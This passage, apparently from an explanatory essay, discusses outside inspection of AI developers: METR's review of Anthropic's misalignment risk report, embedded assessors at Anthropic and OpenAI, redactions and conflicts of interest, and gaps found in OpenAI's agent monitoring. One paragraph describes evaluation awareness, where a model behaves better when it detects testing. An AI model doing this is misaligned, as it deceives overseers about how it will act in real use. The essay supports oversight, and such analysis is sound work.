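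METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk.

This distinction matters more than the agreement. If a review would probably reach the same result whether the risk was low or high, a reader learns very little from the result, just as they learn little from the objection of an official dissenter, whose job is to object either way. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason for confidence each time a developer releases a more capable model. A regulator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic might keep relying on that judgement after the main reason for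 it no longer applied.

The review also shows why inspectors need more access than the public has. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers cannot see these examples, so they have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to make the monitoring look good.

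Inspectors who rely on tests also have to allow for evaluation awareness. A model that detects it is probably being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, so its good results are weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

### The terms for outside assessors

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

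OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The lack of a veto over METR is an important protection, because a company that could block unfavorable reports would leave the public with only the favorable ones, as drug companies once did with their trials. Redactions are harder to judge. Some protect legitimate secrets or details that could help an attacker, but a public document also left out the examples that changed METR's mind. Assessors could help readers interpret a redacted report by saying whether the missing passages affected their conclusions. A delay does the most damage when a company is about to release a model, because a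 warning that arrives afterwards cannot prevent the release. An agreed limit on what assessors examine can have a similar effect to a redaction if it excludes the weakest part of the company's safeguards.

Money is another possible source of pressure. METR's long-standing policy has been not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access, and an assessor that wants to return next year has a reason to be tactful. The comparison with bank examiners understates this problem, because a bank cannot refuse its examiners, who work for a government agency that can punish it. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors.

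Even so, inspection by invitation has produced useful criticism. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. In October 2026 METR published the gaps they found, including some training runs that OpenAI was not monitoring when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.
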